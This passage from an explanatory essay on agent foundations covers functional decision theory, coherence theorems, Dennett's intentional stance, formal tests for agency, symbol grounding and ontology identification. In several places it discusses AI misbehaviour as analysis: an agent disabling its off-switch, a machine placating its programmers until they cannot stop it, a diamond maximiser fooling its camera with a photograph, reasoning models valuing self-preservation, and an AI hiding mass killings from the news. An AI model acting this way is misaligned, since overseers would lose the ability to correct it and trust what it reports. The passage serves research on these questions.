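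He illustrates the danger with a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he would still value existing. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have them and be miserable.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of these suppositions and describe finding one as an open problem. MacAskill considers FDT only the promise of a theory until someone provides that account. Schwarz suggests that an agent could avoid the impossible supposition by supposing instead that it is the kind of agent that takes one box, which might well be true, since such agents are possible.

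### Demski's reply

Demski answered MacAskill in the comments on the critique. As he understands it, FDT was an umbrella term, left partly vague on purpose. He prefers to defend a related proposal, *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which has a precise standard of success. By that standard, an agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities it had before observing anything.

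MacAskill objected that this standard would make people ignore what they learn. Someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches but has learned she prefers hummus would still have to order avocado. Demski replied that a policy can depend on observations. "Order whichever one you turn out to like" beats "always order avocado", even judged by her original probabilities.

UDT doesn't require any impossible suppositions in a simple one-player game, where the description of the game already specifies who consults the agent's policy, such as the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Demski admits that this doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic, and that UDT is difficult to apply to realistic situations. In those situations, nobody tells the agent which other systems consult its policy, and MacAskill says that this information does not exist.

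Demski also thinks the other theories share the problem. EDT, for instance, fails when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions, as in the 0/0 problem. Demski thinks FDT is at least an attempt to address the difficulty. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks EDT avoids the problem, but FDT's advice is still just as indeterminate.

### The bomb

Even a perfect account of implementation wouldn't answer MacAskill's most vivid example. An agent has to take one of two open boxes. The right one is empty and costs 100 dollars to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted the agent would take the right one. Only one in $10^{24}$ of her predictions is wrong. The agent can see the bomb and a note in which the predictor explains that she predicted "right". MacAskill says an agent following FDT takes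 the left box and burns to death to save 100 dollars.

Demski accepts the advice. He argues that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it, and that a policy should be judged over all the situations that could have arisen. If the agent values its life at 10 million dollars, always taking the left box has an expected cost of

$$10^{7} \times 10^{-24} = 10^{-17} \text{ dollars},$$

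because the predictor almost never puts a bomb there for such an agent. Always taking the right box costs 100 dollars. MacAskill replies in advance that none of this matters to someone who can see the bomb. When an agent knows exactly what each option will bring, he says, it should take the better one.

Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the *simulated* agent sees. If it sees an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb. The prediction is still "left", and an agent that finds a bomb because of a rare error pays 100 dollars and lives. If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the policies are linked as MacAskill describes, and the disagreement remains.

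Schwarz has the same disagreement with FDT over blackmail. He thinks someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once, would be "insane" to refuse just because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. He admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their position from neutral premises.

### Choosing an act or designing an agent

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly support FDT by pointing out that agents who follow it get more utility. MacAskill thinks this confuses the question of which act is right with the question of what kind of agent it is best to be. CDT can answer both. Suppose an engineer is building a robot that will face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor will examine the robot's code before filling the box. The engineer's design then causes the prediction, so she can use causal reasoning to conclude that she should build a robot that takes one box, which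 is worth $990,000 instead of $11,000. She doesn't need a theory of which systems run the same procedure.

Schwarz would instead design an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares about others. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma between copies, two clones each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A clone who cares about the other's years as much as her own counts the total. If the other clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent too and 10 if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is never worse, so she can cooperate without FDT. Schwarz concedes that this agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems hardly ever arise.

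They might arise more often for software, because developers can inspect it and run copies of it. MacAskill doubts that people should program any of the standard theories into an AI. He thinks the best procedure depends on the AI's environment and computing power. For example, if somebody punished every agent that followed FDT, nobody should build one.

The two sides were still arguing in 2026. In June, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which he called a comprehensive case against the theory. In July, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) described the debate as an impasse and proposed resolving it by treating academic philosophers and FDT's supporters as asking different questions. Theories like FDT would then be about which commitments to make, and an agent could be right to commit to refusing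 blackmail even if paying would be better once the threat arrives.

This fits the engineer's problem well, since she chooses the robot's commitments before anyone examines it. It helps less when the prediction came first. Suppose a predictor filled the boxes last year, after simulating the kind of robot it expected engineers to build. The engineer can't cause the million to be there today, so CDT favours a robot that takes both boxes. FDT may still favour a robot that takes one box, but only if the simulation and the new robot count as running the same procedure.

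## When is it correct to say that a machine has a goal?

Searle's critics replied that a machine can be dangerous without real motives, as long as it has a goal. In agent foundations, a system has a goal if its policy gets the highest expected score on some utility function. But any behaviour gets the highest score on some utility function. Without a stricter definition, even a desk fan has a goal, and we can't predict anything about what an AI system will do from knowing that it has one.

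### A utility function for everything

Suppose a desk fan swings left, then right, all day, and stops when somebody unplugs it. Call this routine $\pi$, and give each complete history $\omega$ a value as follows:

$$U_\pi(\omega) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } \omega \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The fan always scores 1, and no policy can score more, so the fan maximises $U_\pi$ perfectly. If its motor burns out, it perfectly maximises a different function, which gives 1 to standing still.

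In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah challenged a common argument in AI safety in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his reasoning to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

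Shah relied on an intuitive idea of goal-directed behaviour. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes it as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. An oscillating fan does not do this, since it keeps swinging even when a curtain blocks its breeze.

The difference matters because predictions of danger depend on what the utility function scores. Soares and Fallenstein's agent disables its off-switch because it scores higher if it keeps running. But $\pi$ prescribes stopping for an unplugged fan, so the fan scores 1 whether or not it is unplugged and gains nothing by resisting. Predicting resistance requires knowing that the system's utility depends on outcomes that shutdown would prevent.

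### What the coherence theorems prove

Shah criticised a family of *coherence arguments*, which are supposed to show that capable agents will maximise expected utility. Suppose a woman prefers juice to tea, coffee to juice, and tea to coffee, and will pay a cent to swap her drink for one she prefers. If she starts with tea, she will pay for juice, then for coffee, then to get her tea back, and end up three cents poorer with the same drink. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. According to these arguments, an advanced AI would not let anyone exploit it like this, so its preferences would be consistent and it would act as if maximising a utility function.

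But the woman has lost something only if she cares about drinks and money. If she enjoys swapping, a utility function over whole histories can rank her three trades above everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any observed behaviour and does not logically require goal-directedness.

Grace replies that coherence arguments still imply a *force* towards goal-directed behaviour, which is a weaker and more plausible claim. If a system already cares somewhat about outcomes, each avoidable loss gives the system, or the people training it, a reason to remove the inconsistency. Developers do often grade AI systems on results, but then the grading makes the system care about outcomes, and the theorems have little to do with it.

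In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, attacks the arguments at an earlier step. People in AI safety had often cited theorems as showing that an agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley looked up these theorems and found that none of them shows this.

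Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rests on four axioms about preferences and doesn't involve exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss, but these arguments place no constraint on preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

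*Completeness* is the axiom Thornley doubts. It says that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent, the dollar would have tipped the balance. She has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and no utility function $u$ can represent it. Treating both comparisons as ties would require

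$$u(\text{egg}) = u(\text{album}) = u(\text{egg and a dollar}),$$

although she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg without one.

There is a money pump for her too. She trades the egg and the dollar for the album, having no preference between them, and then trades the album for the egg alone. Thornley answers that she can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option that is worse, by her own preferences, than one she has already turned down. She then keeps the album. If her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows what trades are coming and can reason backwards from the last one, the policy never makes her act against a preference. It protects her from every money pump that exploits incompleteness.

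Shah says that a utility function fits any behaviour, and Thornley says that none fits this woman. Both are right, because Shah is talking about behaviour and Thornley about preferences. A function over histories can fit whatever she does, including her rule about options she turned down, but no function over eggs, albums and dollars can fit what she prefers. The theorems alone don't show that an advanced AI will pursue outcomes single-mindedly. It might do so anyway, but the evidence would have to come from how people build and train it.

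### Dennett's intentional stance

If having a utility function is too weak a test for having a goal, a stricter test might be whether ascribing a goal to the system helps anyone predict it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this idea from the 1970s onwards. The LessWrong post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises his main statement of it, a chapter of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*.

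Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses its material and the laws of physics, as with a rock sliding down a slope. The *design stance* assumes that it will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict what their computers will do. The *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want, given its needs and purpose. The observer then predicts that it will do what would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. People do this without effort when they see two children pulling at opposite ends of a toy and infer that both want it.

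For Dennett, being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. People tend to object that a thermostat doesn't *really* want the room to be warm. He replies that there is no magic moment between a thermostat and a person at which real wanting begins, only systems that respond to more and more of their surroundings. (What ties a system's goal to one thing in the world and not another is a further problem.)

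Dennett thinks that the patterns are real, and that goals are therefore not a matter of the observer's taste. He imagines Martians who can predict human society particle by particle without ascribing a belief to anyone, and says they would be missing something. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend at six and takes the bus. Her goal is what this trip has in common with the ones she would have made otherwise, by taxi if the bus had broken down, or on foot if there had been no taxis. The Martians can predict her route exactly, but if they know only the physics of the bus trip, they won't know that she would have made the others.

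An observer chooses whether to take the intentional stance towards a machine, but that choice doesn't determine whether the resulting predictions come true. Dennett compares this to seeing a computer that someone has built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. You have to know what a computer is to see it there, but you don't make it up.

Dennett has no doubt that people's behaviour fits a pattern of beliefs and desires. He leaves open, as a separate empirical question, whether the brain has parts that correspond to each belief and desire. If he is right, a machine could have a goal even if no engineer could find where it was stored.

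Dennett is vague about how well the intentional stance has to work, and compared with what. It predicts what a thermostat will do, but so does the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, turn on the heat".

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system as a *device* by giving a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an *agent* by giving a goal and the actions that would best achieve it. Anything can be described in both ways, and the paper calculates which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

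Let $M_g$ be the probability of the behaviour averaged over a list of possible goals, and $M_d$ its probability averaged over a list of possible devices. If an observer considers agents and devices equally likely beforehand, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

The test case is a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons, each of which is a possible goal. An agent usually takes a step on a shortest path to its balloon but sometimes makes a mistake, and the calculation averages over every possible rate of mistakes. A device's move depends only on what is directly in front of it and on its last move. That makes 24 possible situations with four moves available in each, so there are more than $10^{14}$ devices, not counting their mistakes.

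The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached a balloon by a roundabout way | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
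| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference is 6.85, which makes its path about 940 times as probable if it was an agent as if it was a device. The triangle that took a roundabout route used 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still counts as an agent because a simple device would be unlikely to arrive at all. A short rule explains the wall-follower's path much better than a goal does, even though an onlooker might say that it "wants to avoid walls".

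Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on which possibilities the observer has considered. The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that switch goals. When they assumed one fixed goal, the agent score was 92.14, worse than the device score of 64.49. The random triangle is classified as a device with 92% probability, mainly because "agent" and "device" are the only options. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability, relative to the observer's knowledge and abilities.

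A more technical difficulty arises if the list of devices includes every computer program, weighted by length as in AIXI. One of those programs is a planner that accepts any goal, so any agent can be redescribed as a device consisting of this planner and the agent's goal. The redescription adds only a fixed length, which limits how much better the agent description can ever score. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for running time, since planning is slow. But this penalty doesn't apply to the planning in agent descriptions, so almost everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. The line between agents and devices therefore depends partly on how heavily the observer penalises computation.

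### Six moves and a wall

An invented case shows what watching can and cannot establish. A small robot stands in a room with food six squares to the east. It moves east six times and reaches the food. There are three explanations. It may be seeking the food and make the best move 90% of the time, it may be moving at random in four directions, or it may follow the rule "always go east" and obey it 95% of the time. The probabilities of the six moves are

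$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53, \qquad 0.25^6 \approx 0.0002, \qquad 0.95^6 \approx 0.74.$$

The observer can disregard random movement. But if the three explanations were equally likely at the start, "always go east" now has a probability of 58% and food-seeking 42%. More observations of the same kind would not help. After twenty moves east towards more distant food, "always go east" would be almost three times as probable as food-seeking, even if the robot was seeking food.

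Now put the robot against the south side of the room, with food two squares to the east and a wall on the square between. The shortest way round is north, east, east, south. If the robot takes it, the probability is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ for a food-seeker. For a robot that goes east 95% of the time and divides its mistakes equally among the other directions, it is

$$0.95^2 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.00025.$$

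The four moves multiply the odds of food-seeking over "always go east" by about 2,600. If the robot had instead pushed against the wall four times, the odds would have shifted just as far toward "always go east".

Even this doesn't prove that the robot's goal is food. It might be trying to reach that particular square, or it might be following a more complicated rule that also covers walls. Somebody could test further by moving the food. Each such experiment eliminates more rules and rival goals, and the rules that remain get longer.

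### Would it act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. They object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is well suited to stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They also point out that when a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too short to compress, so a description in terms of a goal can't be any shorter.

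Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are

$$\text{right: } 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70, \qquad \text{left: } 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30.$$

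The mouse goes right. If an experimenter makes the cheese more common on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left. It will also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. A mouse that liked turning right would keep choosing right in both cases.

Kenton and colleagues use two more experiments to identify the mouse's goal. In one, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. In the other, the experimenter stops the mouse's choices from affecting where it goes. The mouse then stops adapting even to the cheese, which shows that it had been adapting because of what its choices would bring about. The mouse's utility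 is the variable it still responds to when that variable's effects on later variables have been cut off. Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm built on these tests correctly identifies the decisions and utilities in a system.

The proof, however, assumes that every agent in the system responds optimally to every intervention, and that experimenters can change each part of the system in a way the agents can learn about. If any of these conditions fails, the algorithm may find decisions where there are none. Real systems often respond poorly or not at all, so the theorem is more useful for describing ideal evidence than for collecting it.

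The definition also implies that a thermostat is not an agent by itself. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Once training stops, the policy is frozen, and only retraining would adapt it. On this view, the goal often belongs more to the training process than to the trained system. An AI system that can learn about a new situation while working in it might qualify as an agent by itself.

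*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the definition for depending on how the modeller draws the diagram. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent when the diagram has separate variables for the mechanisms, such as the mouse's decision rule, but finds none in essentially the same causal model without those variables. The paper also replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous measure, based on how accurately a goal predicts the behaviour. A robot that makes the best move nine times in ten would be more goal-directed than one that makes it half the time. This is closer to Dennett's view that there is no sharp line between thermostats and people.

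### Every policy is rational for some believer

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that the triviality problem remains even if the observer knows everything about a system's behaviour, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives. They ascribe to the system a goal and a possibly inaccurate picture of its environment. The ascription is permissible if the system's policy would maximise its chance of achieving the goal at least once in an environment that matched the picture.

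Every deterministic policy is the *uniquely* best one for some combination of goal and environment. One such combination has the system believe that any move other than the one it makes would prevent it from ever reaching its goal. Even a robot that pushes uselessly against a wall is perfectly rational if it believes this about stepping aside. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to identify agents by some special way they behave, and they name Orseau's approach as one that has to meet the challenge.

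The theorem does not refute Orseau and colleagues' results, because their list contained only four goals and they knew the maze. Kenton and colleagues likewise look for the mouse's utility among a few variables, such as position and cheese. Both tests are informative because the researchers restricted the possible goals in advance. McGregor and colleagues admit that they can't yet use their framework to tell which of the permissible ascriptions are better, and they suspect that the answer depends on limits on memory and computation. An agent with little memory can't carry out every policy, so if it follows one suited to a simple goal, that might be stronger evidence that it has that goal.

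The framework of McGregor and colleagues also shows how far an ascribed belief can be from an ordinary one. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that a system has already succeeded once and is now in room X, where pulling lever A would bring a second success. Otherwise it has failed and is in room Y, where pulling lever B would bring its first. It can't tell the rooms apart. If its goal is to succeed at least once, it should pull B, because its choice matters only in room Y. An observer may then say that it acts as if it were certain of being in Y, although the evidence favours X by nine to one. McGregor and colleagues prove that beliefs ascribed in this way can always be updated by a version of Bayes's rule that also assumes the goal has not yet been achieved. They don't claim that the system reasons about any of this, and they leave open what else, if anything, a "true" agent would need.

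### Predicting what nobody has seen

Shah has also objected to the intentional stance, arguing that a summary of past behaviour cannot, on its own, predict whether a system will be dangerous in a new situation. A reviewer of *Grokking the Intentional Stance* praised Shah's comment on it, but complained that if agency depends on the observer, it is unclear what anyone should do about the risk from AI.

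One answer is that attributing a goal to a machine does more than summarise its past behaviour. "It is seeking the food" implies that the robot will go round a wall it has never met, while "it always goes east" implies that it won't, so attributing the goal makes a prediction that can be wrong. But Shah's objection still applies when several goals fit the past behaviour equally well. If the food was always in the east during training, nobody can tell from the training records whether the robot will follow the food or head east once the food is moved. Dennett himself allowed that the intentional stance fails in some unusual conditions, just as you can't predict from a computer's design what it will do when submerged in liquid helium.

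Kenton and colleagues propose running the experiment. This works for mice in mazes, but less well for the situations that matter most, since nobody can safely test whether a system would seize control of a power grid by giving it a real chance to do so. A simulation is safer, but a capable system might notice that it is in one.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends looking inside a system, because understanding its mechanism seems the best way to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with the post's claim that a system stops looking like an agent once someone understands it well enough to predict it better without the intentional stance. A dangerous machine would not become safer just because an engineer understood how it worked. Dennett's example of the Martians supports a better view, that the pattern of goal-directed behaviour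 is still there even for observers who don't need it to make predictions.

Shah's objection therefore limits the intentional stance without making it useless. The stance yields hypotheses about what goal a system has, but people need experiments, knowledge of how the system was trained, or some understanding of its mechanism to choose between them before the system reaches a new situation.

### Recent definitions that do without minds

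People who write rules for AI have to act before any theory settles these questions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science. The loosest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. Franklin and Graesser's 1997 definition requires an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda", which Jaeger would say only living things can do. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance.

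Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own account has four dimensions: how far a system acts without outside direction, how much effect it has on the world, how complex its goals are, and how many domains it can work in. They say explicitly that an agent need not have humanlike mental states. A robot may cross a room and carry out complicated tasks there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. They use the four dimensions to profile systems such as the Go program AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving cars.

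Such a profile is more useful to a regulator than a single verdict, because a system that acts alone in a narrow domain needs different rules from a general one that asks permission at every step. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assume that the systems pursue goals. Someone still has to establish which goals, and a profile can't do that in place of the wall or the ice.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, holds that an agent needs mental states, but as a functionalist she allows that a machine can have them. She leaves open whether AI systems are conscious. By her criteria, current reasoning models that value their own preservation and respond at least weakly to reasons are "emergent agents". Future models whose personality stays stable over time would be genuine agents.

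These two accounts are closer than they look, since both judge a system by what its states do and neither requires it to feel anything. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could attribute a goal to a robot from its behavior alone, while Sekatskaya would also need to find something inside it that plays the right role.

Her criterion for self-preservation is too loose. She says that a system values its preservation if its internal states carry out processes that require its present architecture to continue. A payroll program that runs overnight also has to keep running until morning, but nobody would say that it values its survival. Kenton and colleagues' experiments would distinguish such a program from a system that does. An investigator could threaten to stop the system and see whether it acts differently. If it does, the investigator could then arrange for its task to be finished whether or not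 it keeps running. If the system then stops resisting, it wanted to survive only to finish the task, like Russell's robot with the coffee, whereas continued resistance would show that survival is itself one of its goals.

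## How can a machine's goal refer to something in the world?

An experimenter can move the food to find out whether a robot was heading for it or just going east. A designer already knows the goal and has to write it into a program that contains only numbers. A utility function scores the values of variables in a model, and something has to connect those variables to the world.

Searle argued that manipulating symbols by rule never gives them meaning. Programmers face a version of this problem, whatever his argument implies about minds. A programmer can name a variable "diamonds" to help her colleagues read the code, but the program would run the same way if she called it "x".

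Alignment researchers often discuss a machine whose designers want it to make as much diamond as possible. Unlike happiness, diamond can be defined briefly, as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. The definition is imperfect, since it also fits about a quarter of the carbon atoms in butyl rubber. But it fits nearly all the atoms in a diamond, so a machine that counts such atoms would still score best by making diamonds. The remaining problem is to connect the definition to actual diamonds.

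### A dictionary and nothing else

Stevan Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton, named the general difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asks readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters, so the learner moves from one entry to another without finding out what any of them means. Someone who already speaks another language might still manage it, as people have deciphered ancient scripts, by guessing what the writers were likely to discuss. Someone with no first language would have no basis for such guesses. Harnad adds that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help her either.

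The symbols in a purely formal system mean something only because people read a meaning into them. Harnad calls this meaning *parasitic* on the meanings in our heads, and asks how it could be *intrinsic* to the system. Defenders of such systems usually answered that somebody only has to connect the symbols to the world "in the right way". Harnad thinks making that connection is nearly the whole problem.

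His own solution has three layers. The system keeps copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina, and compares them to tell one input from another. It then learns, perhaps with a neural network, which features reliably separate horses from the other things it has encountered. Finally it names these categories and combines the names. A system that has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way could recognise its first zebra from the description "horse with stripes".

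*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's problem affects only systems that manipulate symbols by rule, whereas Searle's argument also targets neural networks. Harnad also thinks his problem can be solved. The roboticist Luc Steels later declared in the title of a paper that it had been. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) instead calls the problem ill-posed, because the problem assumes that intelligence consists of manipulating formal symbols.

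Harnad's method would let a machine learn to recognise diamonds from labelled stones. But the features it learns separate diamonds only from the fakes in its training set, and a new fake might have all of those features. This is a bigger problem for a machine that maximises the output of its own detector than for one that sorts whatever stones it is given. The maximiser will search for anything that triggers the detector, and fakes may be easier to make than diamonds.

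Harnad wrote in a note that grounding is a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general. If an automated dictionary does its job, nobody needs its symbols to have intrinsic meaning. He is right about the dictionary, but a machine built to make diamonds can't do its job unless its goal is somehow connected to diamonds, though the connection doesn't have to be intrinsic.

### The photograph and the atom count

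The easiest goal to write down is to point a camera at a tray and set the machine's utility to the number of diamonds in the picture. Suppose the machine can either spend a day making five diamonds with a press or tape over the lens a photograph of a jeweller's window that shows 500. The photograph scores a hundred times as much. A machine that chose it would be following its utility function correctly, because the function counts diamonds in the picture rather than on the tray.

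Soares and Fallenstein doubt that punishing such tricks would help, because a capable machine would do best by placating its programmers until they could no longer stop it. They would rather score the state of the world itself. In a follow-up paper, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Soares separates the problem of learning to achieve goals in the world from that of inferring what that world is.

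A goal about the environment has to use the machine's model of the environment. The wiki article *ontology identification* describes a deliberately simple model, in which each atom is a number that stands for its element, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. Carbon is 6. The utility of a predicted future $\omega$ is then

$$U(\omega) = \text{the number of 6s in } \omega \text{ whose list contains exactly four 6s.}$$

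The machine's model predicts that taping up a photograph would create no new diamond, so the press now scores higher, even though the photograph would make a better picture.

This works only because the programmers know how the model represents carbon. AIXI's models can be any programs, and its designers understand only what those programs output. One of these programs might contain an accurate simulation of every atom on the tray, but there is no general rule for finding that simulation. In the article's most extreme example, a program predicts the camera's output by simulating a universe where a civilisation evolves and persuading that civilisation to make the predictions. To count the diamonds on the tray, somebody would have to find the civilisation inside the program and work out which of its thoughts were about the diamonds.

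### When the model has no atoms

Programmers could avoid that search by allowing the machine only models made of indivisible atoms, as a chemist of 1900 might have imagined them. But real atoms have parts, which quantum physics describes. According to *ontology identification*, a machine limited to these models would explain the experimental evidence by supposing that its camera is connected to an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics. This would be the simplest hypothesis available to it, since its models don't allow carbon atoms to have nuclei. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside this imaginary computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do in the real world.

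Allowing quantum models isn't enough to prevent this. If the utility function gives the same score to every world without basic carbon atoms, nothing the machine does in those worlds can affect its score. It will therefore choose its actions based only on their effects in worlds that do have such atoms, however improbable those worlds are.

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned about nuclei would decide that carbon atoms are the ones with six protons, and would go on wanting diamonds. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) looked for a procedure that would let an artificial agent do the same. He calls a model's list of possible states its *ontology*. An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it replaces its ontology and its old goal is no longer well defined.

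De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal. For each state $s$ of the new model, a map $\phi$ gives a probability to each state $t$ of the old one. The new utility is the average of the old utilities,

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(t).$$

To choose $\phi$, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, so that each model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The maps should also preserve predictions about sensor readings. His program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error.

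He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, and can tell whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map the program found in ten attempts matches the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle square almost equally between the old second and third.

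The first row below shows de Blanc's result. The second applies the same map to the goal of standing on the third of the four squares, which he did not consider.

| Old goal | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand on the third square | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The first answer is the expected one, but the second is less convincing. Suppose the designers chose the third square because it has a trapdoor that somebody should guard. In the longer corridor, the trapdoor could be under square 3 or square 4. The map doesn't show which, because the three inner squares look the same to the agent.

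De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. The corridor is also an easy case, since the new model only divides the same space more finely. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that researchers have treated several problems as one, and that changes of granularity are only one group of these problems.

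Even a perfect map between theories would leave some questions open, such as whether the machine should count a crystal of carbon-14 as diamond. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. According to *ontology identification*, the answer depends partly on values, much as people who learn how a chimpanzee's brain resembles ours still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Laboratory-grown diamonds raise a similar question for jewellers. They have the same structure as mined diamonds, but some customers want only mined stones, and physics can't determine whether the machine should follow those customers' preference.

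The machine could ask its programmers. But if its goal also defines a programmer as a certain arrangement of basic atoms, it may be unable to find any programmers in its new model.

All of this could happen without a revolution in physics. A practical machine would use rough descriptions of a factory for some purposes and detailed ones for others, rather than representing it atom by atom. It might discover a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new particles.

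### Diamonds and ghosts

Most human goals have no definition as short as diamond's, so Soares and Fallenstein want machines to learn from people what to value. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that it is hard even to say what such a machine should learn. People mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly. A mother wants her son abroad to be well, and would not be satisfied with forged cheerful letters. Her son's health is what statisticians call a *latent variable*, one that a model uses to explain observations but that isn't itself observed.

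Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. They give a low rank to any world whose pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may then learn that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. In that case, it has learned to improve people's estimates of how good the world is, when it should have learned to improve the world itself.

The obvious correction, aiming for the true value of the latent variable, can fail because the variable belongs to a person's model, which may be wrong. If somebody wants ghosts to be happy, an AI that adopts her model will make bad predictions. A more accurate model will contain nothing that corresponds to a ghost, so her utility function will be missing one of its inputs.

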